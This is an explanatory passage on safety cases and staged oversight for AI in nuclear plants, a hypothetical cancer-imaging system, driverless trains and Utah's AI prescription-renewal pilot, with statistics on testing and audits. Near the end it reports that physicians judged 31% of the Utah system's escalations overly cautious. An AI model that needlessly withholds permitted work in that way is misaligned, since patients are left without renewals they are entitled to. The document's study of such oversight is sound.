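The first sub-claim is easy to forget because no test result bears on it directly. In the 2023 nuclear pilot by ONR and the Environment Agency, Adelard wrote a mock case that made the same step explicit. It replaced "the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound" with "the system meets its requirements", and added a separate claim that meeting the requirements is enough. It then split the claim about requirements into one for the start of operation and one for the future. Without the separate claim, a reactor controller could meet a specification that omits scale in the cooling jacket and still appear to have a complete case.

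The hospital's case would fail if it had lost touch with too many of the patients whose scans the software cleared. Of the 81 cancers that the software cleared, doctors who reread the scans found 36, and the other 45 emerged only during two years of follow-up. Suppose the hospital lost touch with one cleared patient in six. If the software missed cancers at the same rate among those patients as among the rest, the follow-up would have overlooked nine more. The software would then have cleared 90 of 909 cancers, and the upper end of the interval would reach 12%, but the pass mark requires it to be below that. The hospital would have to trace more of those patients, perhaps through a national cancer registry, before it could make the second sub-claim.

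Smaller doubts add up too. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims should be only about 77% confident that all five are true, if the doubts are independent.

### Methods for building the case

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for the learned component alone. It has six stages, and in each one the developer fills in a template for part of the argument. For the imaging software, the stages would work like this:

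1. *Safety assurance scoping.* The developer takes the safety requirements that the wider system places on the software, such as "do not clear a patient who has a visible tumour", and describes where the software will work.
2. *Safety requirements assurance.* Engineers turn these into requirements that they can test, such as a maximum share of cancers cleared on each scanner model.
3. *Data management assurance.* The developer specifies what data the software needs, collects it, and shows that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
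4. *Model learning assurance.* The developer justifies the choice of model and training method, and tests it during development.
5. *Model verification assurance.* Testers check the finished model against the requirements, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. *Model deployment assurance.* The developer shows that the model still meets its requirements inside the real system, including when inputs go wrong.

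A problem at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier stage. AMLAS sets no pass marks. It also takes the wider system's safety requirements as given, so even a flawless AMLAS case can rest on the wrong requirements. York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), addresses this by starting with the whole system and its surroundings.

| Method | Covers | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
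|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The learned component | Evidence and an argument for each of six stages | Whether the wider system's requirements are right |
| SACE | The whole autonomous system | Operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe design, and behaviour outside the intended context | Detailed evidence for the learned component, which AMLAS can supply |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | A safety case, independent assessment, and measures that reveal when a claim proves false in use | Pass marks and choice of technology |
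| BS 30440 | Healthcare AI | Evidence that an auditor can check, from the first idea through development, validation and deployment to monitoring | How to argue that the risk is acceptable overall |

UL 4600, an American standard, is particularly useful for challenging a safety case because it contains long lists of hazards and mistakes that the case's author has to consider. BS 30440, a British standard of 2023, is closer to a checklist. The hospital could use AMLAS for the software, SACE for the route from scan to discharge letter, and BS 30440 to look for omissions. But meeting a method's requirements does not make a system safe. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) makes the same point about the many published sets of AI principles, and says that someone must break each principle down into claims and decide what evidence would support them.

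### The two-part nuclear test

British nuclear operators have to justify a computer-based safety system in two ways. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) calls the first *production excellence*, which requires developers to follow current technical standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. Before installation, people who took no part in the specification or design must check each phase of production. Others who had no part in making the system must devise the on-site tests.

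The second part, *independent confidence-building measures*, requires a team independent of the suppliers to examine the finished software, how the developers made it, and the test programme. ONR would like this team to use different techniques from the developers', because a method that missed a fault once will probably miss it again. If the team finds many faults, ONR also doubts the quality of production, which should have removed them.

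If an operator claims fewer than about three failures in ten demands, ONR requires a robust justification, which the two-part test can provide. ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based system with current techniques. By the zero-failure bound, three failures in ten corresponds to nine demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 to about 30,000.

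Slight doubt about a safety argument can raise the overall chance of failure far above the rate it claims. Suppose an operator is 99% confident that a trip fails once in 10,000 demands, and assumes the worst case, in which the trip always fails if that belief is wrong. The overall chance of failure on a demand is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. Two separate lines of support reduce this doubt. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

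AI makes both parts of the test harder to meet. Developers can seldom remove a trained model's faults phase by phase, so Adelard thinks that complying with even a good standard may offer limited assurance. Outside checkers can still use *static analysis*, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program will not crash. But this does not show that the trained weights give the right answer, so for that the checkers must rely on testing. If they test with scans labelled by the same doctors who labelled the developer's scans, the two parts share a source of error, and together they may leave nearly as much doubt as one part alone.

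The test lets an operator make up for weaknesses in how a system was produced with *compensating measures*, but each measure must address the particular weakness. Another thousand test scans cannot make up for a lost record of who labelled the training data if nobody knows whether the new scans came from the same pool as that data. A separate conventional trip on a reactor is a better compensating measure because it works regardless of what is wrong with the AI.

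Adelard suggests that ONR consider replacing the two parts with a more detailed set of claims, arguments and evidence, along with tests of particular properties. An assessor could then give the imaging software full credit for refusing blurred scans and little for recognising rare tumours. The change would have a drawback if it weakened the demand for independent checking, which matters more when the developers cannot fully explain their model.

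### What reviewers found missing in the nuclear exercises

ONR's sandboxes let regulators and operators try out arguments for specific uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. In the 2023 pilot, one application was the robot in a sealed glovebox, and the other was software that helped decide which plant components to inspect for defects. Human inspectors detect about 90% of such defects. In one version of the proposal, they would skip any component the software marked as not needing inspection, a decision very similar to discharging a patient.

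The reviewers began by rewriting both proposals, since one was possibly too broad and the other too poorly defined. ONR and the Environment Agency report that there may be no established good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems in use. The participants thought it would be hard to train an AI to detect that its camera or lighting had failed, and wanted conventional safeguards for such faults. Some tests that a manufacturer would normally run at the factory may have to take place on site, because lighting and temperature can change the results.

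The claims in the 2026 exercise's mock safety case were that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will meet them in the future.

| Task | What the AI would do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Checking welds | Sort X-ray images into clear and defective, then decide which defects need action | Detect 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence |
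| Measuring waste sludge | Estimate from video how runny the sludge is, and advise an operator how far to fill a container | Assess at least two of every three drops correctly |
| Sorting solid waste | Pick out certain items by sight; a conventional detector checks their radioactivity | No waste in the wrong category, as with the present manual process |

In the weld task, a radiographer would review the images the software flags as having defects that need action, and only a sample of those it clears. Detecting only 29 defects without a miss would meet the target. Suppose 100 of 10,000 welds have a defect that needs action and the software clears ten of them. If the radiographer rechecks 5% of the cleared images, the sample has only about a 40% chance of containing any of the ten. The developers had also trained and tested the models without any images of sound welds, so the tests cannot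 show how often the software would raise a false alarm, which determines how much work it would save.

The sorting task has a more serious gap. The learned part currently detects about 80% of the items it should find, while the manual process sends none to the wrong category. The radioactivity detector checks the items the AI picks out. If it checks only those, it can reject a wrong choice but cannot find an item the AI missed. Of every 1,000 items the AI should find, about 200 would then need another safeguard. For the sludge task, the operator had not yet created a training set.

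Several problems applied more widely. Few people in the nuclear industry understand both AI and the job it is meant to do. Suppliers may withhold training data as intellectual property, although the operator remains legally accountable for the system. When requirements are incomplete, risk assessors have no clear way to decide what counts as a failure. There is also little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. ONR still found no fundamental reason why the proposals would conflict with existing regulation, but it based this on limited information, and whether a finished system could pass would depend on its detailed design.

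### A case for a driverless train

The German research project safe.trAIn worked on safety arguments for driverless regional trains, which need software to recognise people and objects on the track. The invented figures below illustrate what a safety case for such software would have to prove.

A train travelling at 120 km/h that slows by 0.8 metres per second every second needs about 700 metres to stop. The top claim for the component might therefore be that it detects a person on the track at 700 metres in at least 99% of encounters. Under AMLAS, developers would take this requirement from the wider train system and provide suitable data, a justified model and independent tests.

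Testers have to count encounters rather than images. If the camera takes ten images a second, the train collects about 210 while it covers the last 700 metres. Software that missed a person in 10% of images at random would almost never miss them in all 210. But it may fail to detect someone in a dark coat at a tunnel entrance in every image until the train is too close to stop. To support the 99% claim with 95% confidence, testers need 299 separate encounters without a failure, in varied weather, clothing and light.

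People on the track are rare, so the testers would have to stage encounters with actors or dummies on a closed line and use simulation for the rest. Neither source fully represents a frightened child or a person lying down in snow. A year in which the train hits nobody would be weak evidence, since there may have been nobody on the track. The safety case also needs a separate claim about false alarms. At ten images a second for 16 hours a day, software that wrongly sees a person once in a million images would brake unnecessarily about every two days. Engineers could reduce this by requiring a detection in several images in a row, but the train would then brake later.

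### What an assessor does

A good assessor reads the top claim before the results and compares it with the intended use. If the hospital wants the system to discharge adults of any age but the study included only those under 80, the assessor either narrows the claim or asks for more evidence.

The assessor then traces a sample of the data back to its source. For each scan, the assessor finds the original image and the patient's diagnosis, and checks who established the diagnosis and whether the patient also appears in the training data. If 59 randomly chosen scans have no errors, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the records are wrong. That may not be precise enough for a claim about a 1% error rate, so the most important records need a larger sample.

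Next, the assessor reruns some of the tests. The locked software should give the same answers as in the study, and any difference suggests that someone changed the version or the settings. Repeating the tests on the same scans can't reveal a flaw in those scans, so the assessor also needs new scans, preferably from a source the developer did not choose.

To find counter-evidence, the assessor can look for incident reports from other hospitals, abandoned trials and earlier versions of the software that failed, and can ask the radiographers which scans they would least trust to the software. Sub-claims that nobody has tried to disprove deserve extra attention.

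The assessor changes each assumption by a plausible amount and checks whether the conclusion still holds. In doing so, the assessor would notice the patients lost to follow-up. The assessor could also ask what happens if the share of patients with cancer doubles, or if declined scans arrive over a holiday weekend.

The assessor can accept a safety case in part or with conditions. The assessor might accept it for two of the hospital's three scanner models, on condition that the hospital holds each discharge letter for a day and traces the missing patients by a set date. Each condition needs an owner and a consequence if it is not met, because otherwise the hospital can leave it open indefinitely. A condition should not replace evidence that the top claim depends on. If the software's miss rate is unknown, the assessor should not accept a promise to measure it later, because that would not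 protect patients who go home in the meantime.

Typical reasons for refusal include:

- The evidence comes from use with a reviewer, but the claim is about the software acting alone.
- The developer chose or changed a pass mark after seeing the results.
- Nobody can show which version of the software produced the results.
- The case relies on a fallback or a human check that nobody has tested.
- The overall result is good, but an important group contains too few cases to judge.
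- The independent checkers found many faults, and the developer fixed each one without asking why there were so many.
- The case combines small amounts of credit from several weak safeguards. ONR warns its inspectors about this because such systems may fail together, and says that their combined claim should be no better than about one failure in ten demands.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

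In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the task as a paperwork exercise. They also left many hazards unresolved.

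Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this kind of failure is built into the method. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. AI developers are especially prone to this bias, because a large set of test results nearly always includes some impressive figures, and the developer chooses which results to put in the case.

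Defenders reply that a good safety case includes its authors' doubts. ONR expects a safety case to give a balanced view, identify potential weaknesses and explain how any outstanding safety issues will be dealt with. This helps, but authors can choose to list only harmless weaknesses. They would find it harder to evade a requirement to state, for each main claim, what finding would make them withdraw it.

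Independent review is another safeguard, but appointing an independent reviewer is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser too. Reviewers need time, access to the raw data and no financial interest in approval. A hospital could pay a second team to write the strongest possible case against the system, and give the assessor both cases.

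Publishing the case would let outsiders find errors that neither team noticed. Developers object that this could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Those are good reasons to remove some technical details, but rarely to hide the pass marks, the number of cases tested or the results for each group of patients.

ONR built lessons from the Nimrod review into its inspection guide on safety documents, and its safety case guidance has an appendix on the traps the review exposed. These changes only partly address Leveson's criticism, because the operator still writes the case and wants permission.

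### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. A fair test would compare accident rates at similar plants or hospitals with and without safety cases, but serious accidents are too rare for a reliable comparison, and countries that require safety cases differ in many other ways from those that don't.

British offshore history is weak evidence that safety cases prevent disasters. Piper Alpha was the only disaster on its scale in the 25 years or so before safety cases became compulsory in 1992, and there has been none in British waters since. But if the rate had stayed at one in 25 years, there would have been about a 26% chance of no such disaster in the next 34 years. Even if the rate did fall, safety cases may not be the cause, because operators also improved their equipment and a different regulator took over.

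Testing whether safety cases help assessors find flaws would be easier than measuring their effect on accidents. Researchers could plant known errors in the evidence for a system, give half the assessors a structured safety case and the other half the same documents without one, and compare how many errors each group found. If the group with the safety case found more, that would justify using safety cases for assessment, even if their effect on accidents remained unknown.

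### Using language models to write or review the case

A language model can draft a safety case in minutes, and the result may look complete. Adelard warns that such models produce plausible but wrong text, and that readers do not always notice the errors. In a safety case, the error could be a well-written argument that does not follow from the evidence. A model trained on many safety cases may also include the usual claims but omit a hazard specific to the hospital. Writing the case by hand is slower, but it makes staff think through how the system could hurt someone, as Cullen intended.

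ONR requires a safety case to disclose where AI was used, including for drafting text, compiling arguments and safety analysis. The operator must make sure the material is fit for purpose. Adelard classes the use of language models to analyse or generate safety documents as having little direct effect on safety, but warns that the effect can be significant if nobody checks the output.

Using a model to review a safety case is probably safer than using it to draft one, provided that a person also does the full review. The model could look for figures that differ between documents, claims with no evidence and unanswered doubts. An operator can test it by planting errors. If the model finds 30 of 40, its estimated detection rate is about 75%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The operator should also count its baseless objections. The planted errors should include false reasoning as well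 as wrong numbers, because a model that spots a mistyped percentage may still accept a bad argument. The same model should not both write and review a case, since it is likely to accept its own mistakes.

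## Handing over authority in stages, monitoring and controlling changes

All the evidence in the hospital's safety case comes from past patients, so an assessor who accepts the case is predicting that the AI will also be safe for future patients. The hospital can test that prediction by handing over authority in stages. At first, a doctor reviews every AI decision before it takes effect. Later, decisions take effect immediately and a doctor reviews all of them afterwards. Finally, doctors review only a sample.

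The plan below is invented. An obvious cancer is one that all three doctors on a panel can see.

| Stage | Entry criteria | Stop or go back a stage if | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before: a doctor reads each scan before the discharge letter leaves | The assessor has accepted the case for the installed version | The software proposes to discharge someone with an obvious cancer | Any doctor who reads the scans |
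| Review afterwards: the letter leaves at once, and a doctor reads each cleared scan within two days | The software has referred 299 obvious cancers in a row, which takes about 75 days | The software clears an obvious cancer, or a cleared scan waits more than two days | Any doctor, or the manager of the reading list |
| Sampled review: doctors read 100 cleared scans a week, chosen at random | Another 299 obvious cancers without a miss, and staff reached every patient they had to recall | The audit results cross a fixed limit, the software declines more than 5% of scans, or someone changes the software or a scanner | Any doctor, the hospital's safety lead or the regulator |

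A single doctor can stop the system, but restarting it should require approval from both the safety lead and someone outside the project. People who have worked towards a launch for two years tend to see every stop as a false alarm.

Reviewing decisions afterwards protects patients only if staff can still undo them. If a hospital wrongly discharges a patient, it can telephone them two days later with little harm done. A plant cannot undo a valve movement that has overheated a reactor, so it widens the controller's limits step by step instead. Reviewing every decision afterwards also saves doctors no time, which gives managers a reason to cut the stage short. The plan should therefore tie the end of the stage to results rather than a date.

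### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah has put such a staged plan into practice. Doctronic, an American medical chatbot company, built an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties had signed by 24 October 2025.

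The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original and the drug is on an agreed list of 192. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances but includes some drugs for which a mistake can be serious, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and laboratory tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacy receives an order marked as coming from an AI. If the answers conflict or the case falls outside the guidelines, a physician takes over. Patients and pharmacists can ask for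 a physician at any time.

The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed text set the end of phase one at 250 patients, whatever they take. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The rule has since changed. Under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

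Reports also conflict on phase two. Fortune (2026) put checks at 10% after the first 250, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes phase two as a 10% sample. Under the agreement, however, physicians review every phase-two decision, and sampling begins only in phase three.

The new rule for leaving phase one is better. Under the old rule, the first 250 patients might have included only a handful on blood thinners, and a good record with allergy tablets would have released blood thinners too. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 from each group, before every group has moved on. One weakness of the new rule is that the same patient can count several times, and Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients return for a second or third renewal. If 125 patients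 supply two prescriptions each, and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.5, the 250 prescriptions are equivalent to about 167 independent cases.

### Pass marks and the first results

The agreement requires the company to measure how often the AI approves a request in phase one, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the order reaches the pharmacy, but sets no pass mark for any of these. A later Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, does have pass marks. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The 98% mark allows at most four disagreements in 250. If physicians' true rate of agreement with a system were 97%, it would pass that mark about one time in eight.

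In May 2026, Utah released results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report percentages, which the table shows as cases per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of those | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of those | 698 |
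| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician found this overly cautious | 31% of those | 87 |

Neither account gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample contained 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval around the 97% would run from about 91% to 99%. With 250, it would run from 94% to 98%.

The 97% also overstates the system's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so the second opinion could only raise the score. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals and independently questioned 9% of them, both would have approved only about 83%. The AI would be far below Legion's 98% on the first physician's verdict alone, and it would fall short even at 97%.

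The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who have the relevant training but whose employer wants the system to advance. They also judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered, so a renewal could count as a success even if the patient had forgotten to mention a new medicine. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. Agreement is a reasonable standard for matters of opinion, but it cannot show that the AI and the clinicians were all missing the same fact.

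### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called in a letter for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

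The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board is advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

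The reply is convincing for phase one, in which stopping would have protected few patients. It is weaker for the later phases, because a promise to cancel if benchmarks are missed means little until those benchmarks have numbers. Other critics had similar doubts. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points to limited pre-launch evidence, no plan for independent evaluation, and terms of service that disclaimed liability. It also notes that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see a patient about other problems.

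The company argues that many people stop taking medicine they need because renewing it is too much trouble. If so, refusing or delaying a safe renewal also does harm. But about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The state has since responded to some of the criticism. It began an independent evaluation, set up a working group with the board, and asked for clearer terms on liability. It also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms. According to the office's answers as of 24 October 2026, the pilot's term ended that month and continuing it would require a new decision. The answers included no record of such a decision or of any group of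 medicines leaving phase one.

### What 250 clean cases prove

If 250 independent cases have no serious errors, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1.2%. If the next 1,000 also have none, the limit for all 1,250 falls to 0.24%. Doctronic's founders expected that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, according to Fortune. At 20,000 renewals a year, there would be 240 serious errors at a rate of 1.2% and 48 at 0.24%.

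The count has to include serious errors that a physician stopped, so the state's lack of serious incident reports after about three months does not show that no serious errors occurred.

Reviewers in phase three would be slow to find serious errors at such rates. A 5% sample of 20,000 renewals a year is about 83 a month. If 0.24% contain a serious error, reviewers would see one roughly every five months, and in that time about 20 would reach patients. The company therefore needs other ways to learn of harm, such as hospital records and calls from pharmacists.

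### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

An operator can watch the system's inputs for early signs of drift. The hospital might count each day's scans by scanner and age group, and measure their brightness. The reactor's engineers might plot feed temperature and catalyst strength. These checks don't require knowing the correct answers, so they give results within hours, but they show only that conditions have changed, not whether the AI still performs well.

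Outputs are just as quick to count. In the earlier example, the imaging system clears 78.6% of scans, which means about 2,200 discharges from the 2,800 scans it reads in a week. That total would normally vary by chance by no more than about 43, so a week with 2,300 discharges needs an explanation. But if the software began to miss 20% of cancers instead of 10%, discharges would rise by only five or six, because only about 56 of the week's patients have cancer. That increase is well within the normal variation, so the weekly count would not reveal the additional missed cancers.

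Only outcomes can reveal such a failure. For cancer, they come from audits, returning patients and registries. For a reactor, they are known much sooner, and engineers can count near misses as well as accidents. If the temperature comes within five degrees of the trip point 20 times for every trip, near misses will reveal a worsening controller long before trips do.

### How long an audit takes to notice

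Suppose an operator audits 100 decisions a week and wants to know if the error rate has risen from 1% to 2%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of audits needed is roughly

*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives 792, or about 800 audits. The operator would expect eight errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new rate. An alarm at 13 or more errors comes close to the chosen risks.

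At 100 audits a week, this takes eight weeks. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a week, it makes about 80 extra errors in that time.

| Audits a week | Weeks to detect the rise | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 160 |
| 100 | 8 | 80 |
| 200 | 4 | 40 |
| 400 | 2 | 20 |

Larger changes show up sooner. A jump from 1% to 5% would usually be clear after about 100 audits.

An operator who repeats the test on every block of 800 audits should expect a false alarm about once in three years. Applying the same test to the total every week would produce more false alarms. A *cumulative sum chart* lets the operator check the results after every case. A chart designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% adds 68 points to a score for each error and subtracts one for each correct decision, but the score never falls below zero. At a 1% error rate the score tends to fall back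 to zero, while at 2% it rises by about 0.4 points per case on average. The operator chooses the alarm level in advance by simulating how often the score would cross it by chance.

The imaging system is harder to audit because errors are rarer among the patients it clears, about 0.25% of whom have cancer. Detecting a rise to 0.5% would take about 3,200 audits, or 32 weeks at 100 a week, even if the auditing doctor spotted every tumour. The hospital can shorten that time by reading more of the scans that were hardest for the software to classify.

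Auditing individual decisions would work less well for a system with a broader task. For example, ADVOCATE is a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H to build AI agents that help manage heart disease, according to Fierce Healthcare. An agent that adjusts a patient's care over months could make a series of changes that each look sensible but together do harm, so auditors would need to sample whole courses of treatment.

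### When a change needs new tests

Monitoring detects changes nobody intended. Operators and developers also make changes on purpose, and they need to decide beforehand which ones trigger which tests.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | All accuracy tests on fresh data, then review of every decision before it takes effect |
| New cut-off for referral or alarm | Error rates at the new setting, and the workload it creates |
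| New scanner model or catalyst supplier | Accuracy in that group |
| New computer or operating system | Stored inputs, which must give the same outputs as before, and the link to the letter or valve |
| Drift alarm | Accuracy on recent cases, once staff know the cause |

Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after physicians had found 31% of its escalations overly cautious. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one passed to a physician. These cases are probably harder than average, and agreement rates measured before the change do not cover them. The signed agreement provides for continuous improvement but does not require the count of 250 to restart after a change. Law professor Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without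 the scrutiny it first received.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The plan has three parts:

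- A description of the permitted changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess.
- A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive and learn about the update.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

For the imaging system, the plan might permit retraining for one new scanner model. Under the protocol, the developer would collect scans it had never used, including 400 cancers from the new scanner and 1,000 from the old ones. The new version would have to clear fewer than 15% of cancers on the new scanner and fewer than 12% on the old ones, with the whole confidence interval below each limit. It would also have to do no worse than the version the FDA first authorised. The impact assessment would cover whether retraining on the new scanner's images could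 make the software worse at reading images from the old ones. If the new version failed any test, the developer would keep the old one in use.

The plan cannot cover unforeseen changes or a new intended use. For example, a developer could not use it to extend the system to children or to let software cleared as an aid to doctors act without one. The developer also runs the tests and judges the results, so the FDA may not discover a weak test until something goes wrong. The protocol should limit how many times the developer can try to pass, because if each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 will pass.

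The draft Annex 22 is stricter for critical uses in drug factories, requiring the model to stay frozen while in operation. The factory may replace the model, but it must assess every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, including the physical objects the model examines, and justify any decision not to retest. Assessing each change as it comes is slower than following an approved FDA plan, which sets the tests in advance, but it copes better with surprises. A hospital can combine the two approaches by insisting on a frozen version between updates that follow a plan.

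### Keeping staff able to take over

An operator can withdraw the AI's authority only if somebody else can do the work. When the imaging system stops, doctors must read the 314 scans a day that it would have cleared. At three minutes each, that takes almost 16 hours, or the work of about two extra doctors every day. A hospital that has cut those posts will hesitate to stop the system even when it should. Such a hospital needs an agreement with other hospitals or a reading service to cover the scans, and it should test the arrangement by switching the software off for a day without warning.

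The weekly audit also helps doctors keep their skill. If five doctors share the 100 cleared scans, each reads 20 a week, and the hospital can mix in old scans with known tumours so that the doctors do not come to expect every scan to be clear. At the reactor, operators could stay in practice by running one batch in ten by hand, including some start-ups. The plant would lose part of the AI's saving on those batches and should include that loss when it calculates the AI's benefit.

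### Reporting incidents and withdrawing authority

An incident at one hospital could happen at any other hospital that runs the same software. EU law gives a device manufacturer up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died. In the United States, the usual limit is 30 days. A hospital that finds a repeatable error should tell the manufacturer the same day.

Utah's rules have become stricter with experience. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports and must disclose complaints and harm it learns of, but its agreement sets no separate deadline for reporting a serious event. The state's newer pilots, in which AI also diagnoses a few minor conditions, must report a serious event within 24 hours. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the report triggers an immediate pause, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. At first, two physicians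 must approve each prescription in these pilots, and the company may apply to advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusion rules.

Operators can usually withdraw authority over one scanner, one drug or one phase of a batch, as Utah did with butalbital and flecainide, or go back to reviewing every decision. Withdrawing authority before investigating is the safe choice, because the hospital can restore it within a day if the alarm was false. If the failure was real, investigators should explain it, test the correction on new cases, and look for earlier decisions with the same fault before the hospital restores authority. For the imaging system, this could mean recalling patients it discharged months ago, so the hospital has to keep every scan and the software version that read it.

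Either the state or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, which also ends the state's promise not to enforce its rules. Until then, the physician's name on each renewal makes responsibility look clearer than it is. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, although the state's published answers describe the licensing standards for such physicians as unchanged. Patients can still sue, but the threat of losing a licence gives that physician little reason to stop the system. A hospital that copies the arrangement should name a person who answers for the system's decisions, give that person the power to suspend it, and make sure they are not penalised for doing so.
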